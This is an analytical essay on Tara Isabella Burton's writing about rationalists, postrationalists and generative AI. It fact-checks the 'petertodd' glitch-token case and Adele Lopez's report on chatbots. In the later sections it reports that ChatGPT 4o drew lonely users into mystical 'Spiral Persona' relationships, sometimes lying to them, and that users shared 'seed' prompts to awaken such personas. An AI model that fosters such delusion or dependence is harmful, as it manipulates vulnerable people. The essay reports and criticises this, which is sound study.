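Burton's main criticism of the postrationalists is that they value spirituality for its effects and treat the question of whether it is true as irrelevant or obsolete. In her account, they treat love spells, church services and psychedelic mushrooms alike as ways to get meaning. Sargeant described the attitude as trying religion "like it's recreational drugs". The writer Sarah Perry hoped somebody might isolate the "micronutrients" in ritual and supply them by other means. Burton thinks this leaves the postrationalists with the individualism they wanted to escape, because each person still decides what counts as sacred. She had once shared the attitude herself, regarding magic as a bargain.

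The criticism fits the people she quotes, but her essay omits an argument some postrationalists make for putting usefulness before truth. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* reproduces a version by Sonya Mann. She argued that believing the facts benefits a person only where they act on them and will suffer for being wrong. On every other subject, it is rational to believe whatever improves one's behaviour or impresses other people, and someone who does this should outcompete someone who insists on facts everywhere. If she is right, epistemic and instrumental rationality can conflict, and Yudkowsky's original promise fails by its own standard. But people seldom know in advance which beliefs they will have to act on. For example, a man who took up energy healing for the company may one day be seriously ill and have to choose a treatment.

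Jacobs doubted that anyone will keep up a practice for long without believing that it is grounded in truth or leads to it. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Religion is Good, Actually*, a LessWrong contributor describes spending about two years looking for another source of meaning and fellowship before concluding that only practising a traditional religion with other people would do. The contributor made that commitment for its benefits and seems to have kept it. The Secular Solstice has also lasted, with gatherings as far apart as Kansas and New Zealand, but rationalists believe what they sing there about death, and they left God out because they think he doesn't exist. Burton's complaint about ignoring truth therefore applies much more to the postrationalists than to the rationalists at the ceremony she attended.

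### "Human godliness"

Burton ends by arguing that the two camps share a faith in what she calls "human godliness". Both think people create the world around them as well as receive it. Rationalists dreamed of abolishing bias and death, and postrationalists dream of oneness and an integrated self. This faith is close to the self-divinization in *Self-Made*, published the same year.

Yudkowsky drew many readers into the movement through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction nearly 700,000 words long. His Harry "wants to discover the laws of magic and become a god". The story describes a hoped-for future in which people have spread among the stars and their children weep to learn that death once existed.

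The other is a young man Burton calls Vogel. A pastor's son, he lost his faith as a teenager in Kentucky, in what he described as a vision of God sacrificed on the altar of truth. He moved to Seattle, worked as a janitor at the university and ran a rationalist reading group, then found a way back to beauty and hope in Nietzsche. (Jacobs noted that Nietzsche called hope the worst of all evils.) Vogel told Burton that Nietzsche's thought, the occult and modern rationality all contain "the implicit desire to become a god". When she asked whether he had this desire, he declined to answer on the record.

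This is the weakest step in the essay, because almost everyone believes that people shape the world as well as receive it. Burton's stronger formulation, that reality is "downstream of our personal psychological power", fits the occultists among the postrationalists, but rationalists believe roughly the opposite. In the Litany of Tarski, a rationalist text that a commenter recited under the LessWrong post *Is Rationalism a Religion?*, the speaker asks to believe a thing if it is true and to disbelieve it if it is false, so the mind has to adjust to reality. The rationalists most afraid of AI also expect people to lose control of what they build, which is hard to reconcile with a belief in human godliness. Burton can still fairly say that many rationalists want powers and lifespans that people once ascribed to gods, and that Yudkowsky's novel makes this ambition part of the appeal.

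Jacobs objected on theological grounds. He wrote that no two impulses could be more opposed than the desire to become a god and *theosis*, the Christian teaching that people can come to share in God's life, because people reach *theosis* through *kenosis*, or self-emptying. Burton presumably agrees, since her doctoral thesis offered *kenosis* as the alternative to the dandy. Without some such distinction, a reader could think she is condemning all hope of becoming more than one is, including the hope of many saints.

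### Who the evidence covers

Burton relied on interviews, visits to events and quotations from blogs and books, but had no survey. Of the people she interviewed and named, Alterman had left the Centre for Effective Altruism, Sargeant had left the Center for Applied Rationality and Vervaeke had always been an outsider. Her only informant who appears to be a practising rationalist is an unnamed acquaintance, who gave her the phrase "truth for truth's sake". People who left a movement because they found it unfulfilling will naturally describe it that way, and those who were content and stayed hardly appear. The essay is good evidence that some people moved from rationalism to ritual for understandable reasons, but it can't show how many did. Surveys like those LessWrong has run of its own users could have answered that question.

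The essay's subtitle refers to "a Silicon Valley culture" that is "going woo". Yet Burton doesn't identify any interviewee as an employee of a technology company, and she met Vogel in a Brooklyn bar. She connects the rationalists with the Valley's founders by mentioning that Thiel gave more than $1 million to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that Elon Musk and the singer Grimes bonded over a rationalist meme. These facts show that some very rich men took an interest in rationalists, but not that engineers are taking up magic.

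Readers still took the larger claim from the essay. Mosaic's *Silicon Valley's Pseudo-Religious Awakening* (2023) introduced it as a story about programmers and engineers who had lost faith in "gizmos and apps". Mind Matters' *The Rational Magicians* (2023) sympathetically presented the postrationalists as people trying to find real meaning in a godless world. A hostile blog post, *The Woo-Woo Idiocy of Our Tech Overlords*, placed Burton's paragraphs about the postrationalists under a picture of Thiel and concluded that such people should not be pushing AI on the rest of us. However, Burton's subjects were mostly writers and Twitter users who were in no position to do so.

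Published replies from postrationalists are scarce. In chavenet's *New Woo Review* (2023), a discussion of the essay on the site MetaFilter, a reader who had spent time around that part of Twitter called it "a vibe" and a convergence of ideas, not a cohesive group. Several others thought Burton had been too gentle about the scene's friendliness to the far right, and put this down to the journal's conservative leanings. Burton mentions the racists and fascists at the edges, but mostly in passing. Yudkowsky had joked in 2020 that the postrationalists were too "post" to have a shared thesis. If so, nobody can say much about what they believe in general, and Burton partly concedes this when she writes that membership is hardly set in stone.

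Rationalists have made some of her criticisms themselves. In the Asterisk article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan says Yudkowsky implicitly promised in his early blog posts that anyone who learned the art of thinking better could solve all their problems and join a small elite shaping humanity's future. Brennan says this is "not true". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is more favourable, recalls in *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* that he had kept his distance partly because the group seemed like a cult with Yudkowsky as its guru. At a conference in Berkeley in 2025, he found people arguing with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone, and toddlers running around the grounds. He decided that the group resembled a cult only as much as the Bloomsbury Group or the early Royal Society had. They may both be right, since Aaronson was describing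 a conference where he was a welcome guest, while Brennan was asking why some rationalist groups had gone badly wrong.

### The form of a belief and its truth

Burton addresses whether concern about AI takes religious forms, but not the separate question of whether AI is dangerous. She calls the extinction of humanity by AI Yudkowsky's "pet concern" and doesn't examine his reasons for expecting it.

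Better evidence about the form has appeared since. In December 2025 Arnold hosted a Secular Solstice in Berkeley for nearly 500 people, including researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Royster reports that Arnold sat in the dark at the edge of the stage and told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it." An AI safety researcher read C. S. Lewis's essay on living under the threat of nuclear war, adapted to be about AI. A choir director said afterwards that she was less pessimistic than Arnold but found his fear plausible. Arnold, who has called himself a "village priest", thought the theme had been important to do once but would be unhealthy as a habit.

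By most standards that is a religious service about AI, but its religious form doesn't make the beliefs behind it false. The rationalists argue that companies trying to build a machine far more intelligent than people will, by default, lose control of it, and that humans can't count on surviving what it does next. A critic can answer that engineers will learn to give such machines the right aims, or that the machines are a long way off. Comparing the rationalists' prediction to the Book of Revelation doesn't bear on either point. Aaronson once found the rationalists' preoccupation with AI bizarre, but changed his mind because of what AI systems had become able to do. He now thinks their biggest mistake was to expect progress to be slower than it was.

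Years before Burton's essay, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave the standard rationalist answer to comparisons of this kind. In *Is Everything A Religion?*, Alexander (2015) complained that almost anything can count as a religion, as Moringiello later did about *Strange Rites*. His example was not stepping in front of buses, which he described as having a commandment and treating crosswalks as holy places. He admitted that some movements feel more religious than others, but he preferred to call them communities because "religion" insinuates that their members believe things blindly.

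*Is Rationalism a Religion?* accepts that rationalist beliefs about AI concern natural events and that evidence could overturn them. But it argues that people who spend their days thinking about a nearly omnipotent being and endless life will feel and behave much as religious believers do, whether or not the being is supernatural. One commenter asked what anyone would do differently if rationalism turned out to be a religion. The post contains a good answer, which is that members should be wary when a leader starts making demands, because almost any demand can be justified if the world is about to end.

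In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan explains why a belief's religious origins don't refute it. He is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he has some stake in the matter. He finds many religious origins for ideas in the AI debate. Late medieval theologians, for example, feared a God who could do anything, and distinguished what he could do from what he had chosen to do, much as researchers now distinguish unaligned from aligned superintelligence. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress is illegitimate because it is Christian hope in disguise. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea, which took over a role left vacant when the promised end of the world failed to arrive. Moynihan sides with Blumenberg and adds that apocalypse differs from extinction,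 since an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction leaves nobody in the universe to care about morality.

Moynihan does think the inheritance can distort people's judgement. His example is the hope that a well-designed AI will settle history's arguments once and for all, which he regards as a leftover from the Christian millennium. He uses the comparison better than most critics do, because he picks out a particular belief to re-examine and leaves the rest to be judged on the evidence.

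The dispute has since become angrier. In 2023 the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres, a former transhumanist who grew up evangelical, calls these movements together a secular religion. On this view, people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up belong to rival denominations of it. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, replied that the framework is "highly polemical" and leaves out the parts of AI's history that don't fit.

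Brennan's more specific objection was that grouping the investor Marc Andreessen with many of Brennan's friends because they all like technology ignores what they disagree about most. Andreessen, who wants AI developed quickly, expects it to change life about as much as the internet did, while these friends expect it to be able to kill everyone or make them immortal. The same objection applies to Burton's attempt to unite rationalists and postrationalists under "human godliness".

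Torres, the best-known advocate of the "secular religion" label, also thinks the danger is real, though for different reasons from Yudkowsky's. Torres believes the race to build superintelligent AI would end with humanity disempowered and eliminated even if it went as well as possible. By 2026 the worry had also spread well beyond the rationalist community. Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller, and he had appeared in a filmed conversation with Senator Bernie Sanders.

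## Fellowships and essays on generative AI

After leaving Vox, Burton freelanced until 2025 and held several fellowships during that time, including the Public Life Fellowship of the Center for Christianity and Public Life in Washington. The fellowship's profile of her dates from before June 2023, since it describes *Self-Made* as forthcoming, and it lists her books but no project. By the end of 2023 she was also a visiting fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University best known for free-market economics. According to Mercatus, her work there covered the "theology of the internet", meaning the internet's effect on people's culture and moral assumptions, and the growing value people place on the private self. The second subject became the main theme of her writing on AI.

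By January 2025 Burton also had a visiting research fellowship at the Catholic University of America, in its Institutional Flourishing Lab. The university then hired her as a lecturer and research fellow. She told The Republic of Letters that she had joined "last week". The interview is undated, but she mentions spending a month in Tbilisi "this summer" and adds "RIP" to the name of USAID, the American aid agency that the government closed in July 2025, so it dates from the second half of that year, most likely late August or September, when the academic year begins. Her most recent biography says she co-directs "Can Beauty Save the World?", a project at the university on beauty and spiritual transcendence, with funding from the John Templeton Foundation.

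### The language of Adam

In November 2024 Burton gave a ten-minute talk at a symposium on spiritual yearning at McGill University in Montreal, recorded in Beauty At Work's *The Lost Word with Dr. Tara Isabella Burton*. She discussed magicians' old hope of recovering the language Adam spoke with God in Eden. They believed that whoever knew it could describe things exactly as they are and change them by speaking. John Dee, astrologer to Elizabeth I, turned to this search after his alchemy failed. In sessions with a medium, he came to believe that angels were teaching him their language, which he compared to an invisible philosopher's stone.

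Burton explained the theory behind this through the Hermetic writings of late antique Alexandria. In these writings, the highest divine reality, the One, is distinct from a lesser craftsman who made the material world. Celestial powers lie between the One and matter, and each corresponds to particular stones, plants and words. A magician who knows the correspondences can draw the powers down, and may also hope to rise above the craftsman. She thinks the magical transhumanism of *Self-Made* began here. The English occultist Aleister Crowley later made human desire itself divine. Burton finds a mild form of the same belief in "manifesting", and cited a poll in which half of Americans said they believed in it and a fifth said they had tried it.

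She also had a personal reason for raising the subject. As a novelist, she feels that a great novel lets its reader into something real. Hermetic thought offers one explanation for that feeling, which is partly why poets from Blake to Yeats liked it. She wanted an account of art that preserves this contact with something real without making the writer a rival to God. She admitted that she had no complete answer, but tentatively suggested that a writer works with language other people have already shaped, and so joins a conversation more than she creates a world. She compared this to a moment in the Orthodox Divine Liturgy when the worshippers welcome angels to sing with them, without claiming to summon them. The "kenotic" novel in her doctoral thesis was an earlier attempt at the same problem.

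In the talk, Burton previewed her history of magic and modernity, which will run from fifteenth-century Florence through alchemy, Freemasonry, Jung and the 1960s counterculture to the personal computer and social media. The historian Frances Yates, who made the phrase "Hermetic tradition" famous, argued in the 1960s that Renaissance magic had helped bring about modern science, but many later historians thought she had greatly exaggerated. Burton said she had her own quibbles with Yates. She will need to document the connection at every stage of her history, including that the people who built computers took ideas from the magicians, since they can sound like magicians without having read any.

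The book is late. An early biography for New York Encounter listed it as forthcoming from Convergent in late 2025, and the one accompanying the McGill recording listed the same publisher but gave the year as 2026. Newer biographies, including the one at Mere Orthodoxy, list Forum as the publisher and 2027 as the year. The book had not appeared by early December 2026. Reletter's directory entry for her newsletter, *The Lost Word*, lists the working title as *The Great Work*, the alchemists' name for making the philosopher's stone.

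### Demons in the language

Burton has written little about AI. A piece listed in RealClearBooks' *On Writing a Novel in the Age of AI* (2025) opens in a Manhattan dive bar. The television is showing Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that became an emblem of the far right and then of occultists, followed by videos of dogs that don't look quite right. She found the effect "ritualistic". She does not seem to have written at length about AI doom since "Rational Magic". Her fullest treatment of AI is a two-part essay published by early July 2026 in The Lost Word, the newsletter she had started about ten months earlier.

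In the first part, *on brainworms* (2026), Burton takes no view on whether AI is conscious. She rejects the complaint that it makes people "less human", which she says irritates her most when it comes from people she would like to agree with. It seems very human to her to be unsettled by a new medium and to try to work out why. She dislikes generative AI and has used ChatGPT only once, to see what a student cheating on her exam might hand in, so she relies on other people's reports of what happens in long conversations with chatbots.

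Burton starts from the fact that words have associations as well as meanings. Some words, images and religious ideas "go" together in a culture even though no dictionary connects them. A language model learns from huge amounts of text which words tend to occur together, so it can reveal these clusters on a scale no single reader could. Burton compares it to the Silph Scope, a device in the Pokémon games that lets players identify the ghosts they meet. She then argues that the clusters, which were in human language before anyone built a chatbot, do to people what demons were said to do. They enter the mind uninvited, change what people notice, and lead them to act in ways they otherwise would not, including by passing the clusters on.

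This is close to the theory of memes, ideas that spread from mind to mind like viruses. Burton credits that theory to Richard Dawkins, whom she opposed in The Atlantic in 2013. She prefers the occult term *egregore*, which means a being generated by a group's shared thought. She traces the term to nineteenth-century French occultists such as Éliphas Lévi and takes her definition from *Meditations on the Tarot*, a Christian book on Hermeticism that she dates to 1967. An egregore acts like a demon but comes "from below", out of human culture. The book's ultimate example is the Antichrist, a false double of Jesus. The MIT Press Reader's *A Demon in a Box?* also applies the word to AI. It uses it for Loab, a disturbing woman in AI-generated images, and explains her as a composite of many people's pictures of monstrous women.

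Burton's favourite word is "brainworm", internet slang for an idea that has taken hold of someone. The word suggests something alive and leaves open whether that thing is conscious. She doesn't practise magic and says so emphatically, but she thinks magicians' debates are useful because magicians spent centuries trying to understand and control this realm of associations.

Her gentlest example is Marsilio Ficino, a philosopher in fifteenth-century Florence who suffered from melancholy, which astrologers blamed on Saturn. To become more jovial, he surrounded himself with whatever his culture associated with Jupiter, including animals, plants and certain chord progressions. Playing Jupiter's music could change his mood whether or not the planet had anything to do with it. Burton thinks that a language model asked for jovial things would do about as well as Ficino did, and that novelists and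 theatre directors use symbols in much the same way. Crowley used them more aggressively, picking sounds and letters to call up "gods" who stood for courage, pride and power, and to take on those qualities himself. Burton calls this "both stupid and wrong", stupid because such clusters of symbols can harm people even if no demon exists, and wrong because the magician treats language as the only God there is and expects to become divine by commanding it, which connects her account of chatbots to the argument of *Self-Made*.

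Burton worries less about generated text in general than about conversations with chatbots, in which people open up as they would to a friend. A friend has brainworms too but is also a person, whereas she considers a chatbot "nothing but brainworms". This view is hard to reconcile with her decision to take no position on AI consciousness, because a chatbot that might be conscious might also be more than a bundle of associations.

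### Checking the two cases

Burton's first modern example comes from an interview with Matthew Watkins. She describes him as a machine learning scientist at OpenAI who used "the 3.0 model of ChatGPT" to talk to two awakened entities. One, petertodd, told him that nothing is fair in this world of madness, and the other, Leilan, was a goddess of light and love.

Several of these details are wrong. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins say they did the work in January 2023 at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Watkins was studying OpenAI's models from outside the company. He worked mostly with versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released before ChatGPT, although he also tried ChatGPT for a few weeks.

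A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models shared a fixed list of 50,257 of them. Some odd strings got onto the list because they were common in the text used to draw it up, but they apparently appeared too rarely in the models' training for the models to learn what they meant. Researchers call these glitch tokens, and " petertodd", with a space in front, was one. Watkins, who did not begin by looking for spirits, describes in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023) how he asked one GPT-3 model to repeat it. When he added the word "immediately" and an exclamation mark, the model began spelling out "N-O-T-H-I-N-G-I-S-F-A-I-R". When he asked for associations and poems, the model often produced tyrants, nihilists and despair, but also a few cheerful verses and some about cryptocurrency.

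Leilan appeared when Watkins asked another GPT-3 model for poems about petertodd. In 2,000 attempts, the model mentioned Leilan 1,042 times and petertodd only twelve. Leilan is a character in Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game, and garbled files from the game were in the text used to make the token list. A contributor quoted in *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traced her design to the red bird of the Chinese constellations. In these experiments, the models were responding to requests for word lists, verses and folk tales, and did not announce that they had awakened. Watkins later published a set of Leilan texts, which he called a creative response.

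The glitch is a problem for Burton's theory. If petertodd were a being generated by human culture, it should appear in any model that has learned from that culture. But according to Martin Fell, who studied the same tokens in GPT-2, that model mostly treated petertodd as a person in cryptocurrency. After OpenAI changed ChatGPT on 14 February 2023, ChatGPT wrote bad verse in praise of the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd. Watkins thought the most likely reason was that the software now split the name into three ordinary pieces. If that change was enough to make the demon disappear, the demon doesn't seem to have much hold on the human imagination.

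Burton could reply that, although an accident left the model with a word it had no meaning for, it produced a dark lord and a moon goddess, two of the oldest figures in storytelling. Watkins himself concluded that machine learning theory might explain why the token caused erratic behaviour, but not why the behaviour took that form. This supports a modest version of her claim, that models have learned stock characters from human writing and sometimes produce them without being asked.

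Burton's second example is more accurate. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by Adele Lopez, describes Reddit users who believed they had awakened a being inside a chatbot. Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, and found that the beings kept returning to spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Users posted "seeds", prompts meant to awaken similar beings for others, and called themselves and their chatbot a "dyad". Burton calls the prompts "spells" and the beings "Spiral Gods", which sound more cultish than Lopez's terms, "seeds" and "Spiral Personas". Burton also says that the users swiftly panicked and disavowed their obsession. Some did, often after catching the chatbot in an obvious lie. Others grieved as if a friend or lover had died when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT 4o on 7 August 2025, and their campaign brought it back within days.

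### The plain explanation

Burton knows the simplest explanation is that a language model continues in whatever style it is given, so it answers like a mystic if someone writes to it like one. She thinks this explanation and the demonic one may both be true.

Much of Lopez's evidence fits the simple explanation. In the few full transcripts Lopez found, users had often started with a seed. About half the seeds Lopez tried on ChatGPT 5 worked. When users disliked Spiralism, their personas expressed dislike for it too.

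Burton's idea that a "collective entity" speaks through a chatbot doesn't explain everything, because it leaves out the company that decides how the chatbot talks. Lopez suspects that 4o was almost the only model to start such conversations without encouragement, and some users were upset to find other people posting what they had taken for private revelations. Lopez found almost nothing of the kind before January 2025, although 4o had been out since the previous May, and then a sudden rise at the beginning of April, just after OpenAI updated the model on 27 March. The timing suggests that the update was a cause, since the associations of the word "spiral" had not changed that week.

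The plain explanation covers why a model writes as it does, but Burton's more interesting claim is about what the writing does to people. A commenter on Lopez's post made an objection that also applies to this claim. The commenter imagined an account of Christianity as an unusual kind of text that infects hosts, who then build large structures to read it to each other in. Such an account would leave out that Christians believe what the text says. In the same way, people who post Spiralist manifestos may believe that they are helping a trapped mind, which would make them misguided altruists. Lopez answered that an infected ant might feel happy too, but the fungus would still be a parasite. Another reader thought it useful to study how such ideas spread without asking whether they are true. The first commenter replied that nobody can predict which ideas will spread without knowing why people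 find them convincing.

The commenter's argument is stronger, and Burton should agree, since she once argued that a scholar must learn to see a belief "from within". Seen from outside, a brainworm looks the same in a Spiralist, a Bitcoin investor or a nun. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post by another writer, asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. Burton's version predicts very little. Lopez at least lists who seemed most at risk: heavy users of psychedelics or cannabis, people with mental illness or a brain injury, and people already drawn to mysticism.

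### Private thought and loneliness

Burton concludes that the contest over AI is between the individual and the collective, not between human and machine. Smartphones and group chats had already left people open to everyone else's opinions, and chatbots take this further. In the sequel, *on inoculating yourself against brainworms* (2026), she admits that she once asked a group chat of writers what they thought of an article she hadn't finished reading. One of them asked the chatbot Claude, which annoyed her until she saw that she had been handing over her judgement too. Earlier in 2026 she spent a month in Venice, keeping in touch with people at home only by post.

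This is a change of emphasis for a writer whose books criticise people for relying too much on themselves. She had told The Republic of Letters that she was moving towards a "classical liberal (and maybe Protestant?)" position, partly under the influence of Zena Hitz's *Lost in Thought*, a book about the value of a private intellectual life. Her older point that people think in a borrowed language makes this position harder to hold. In the essays, Burton wants to strengthen the part of a person that brainworms can't reach, but she calls that part "nebulous" and says we know ourselves only as creatures full of brainworms. As a Christian, she can say that God knows what that part is. Readers without that belief can still practise making up their own minds before asking anyone else, which is most of what she recommends.

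She also recommends novels. In her description, a novel connects one person writing alone with another reading alone, through stories that belong to everybody. Anna Karenina, for example, understands her love for Vronsky through the romances she has read, and Tolstoy lets the reader see both the romances and Anna. Burton calls the chatbot "a kind of anti-novel" because the collective speaks through it in what looks like a private conversation. She accepts that a novel written partly with AI might be interesting or even beautiful. One reader asked where she would put a long television series like *The Wire*, or an audiobook that people listen to together. Neither fits her description of the novel, though many people would say *The Wire* does what she wants novels to do.

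The most serious objection came from a reader of the first part, who had heard for years that people are too lonely and was surprised to read that they are too open to one another. Both can be true. Someone with forty people in a group chat may have nobody to have dinner with, and a lonely person has more reason to confide in a chatbot. Lopez's cases suggest that loneliness played a part, because the relationships often became romantic and the next most common kinds were "friend" and "brother". But the two problems need different remedies. A month without messages may be what a sociable novelist in New York needs, but someone who has spent the spring alone with a Spiral Persona probably needs a friend who will tell him that he is talking nonsense. Burton grants in the sequel that the answer involves "both dealing with other people and learning to be alone", but she devotes nearly all of the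 piece to being alone and leaves communal life for a future one.
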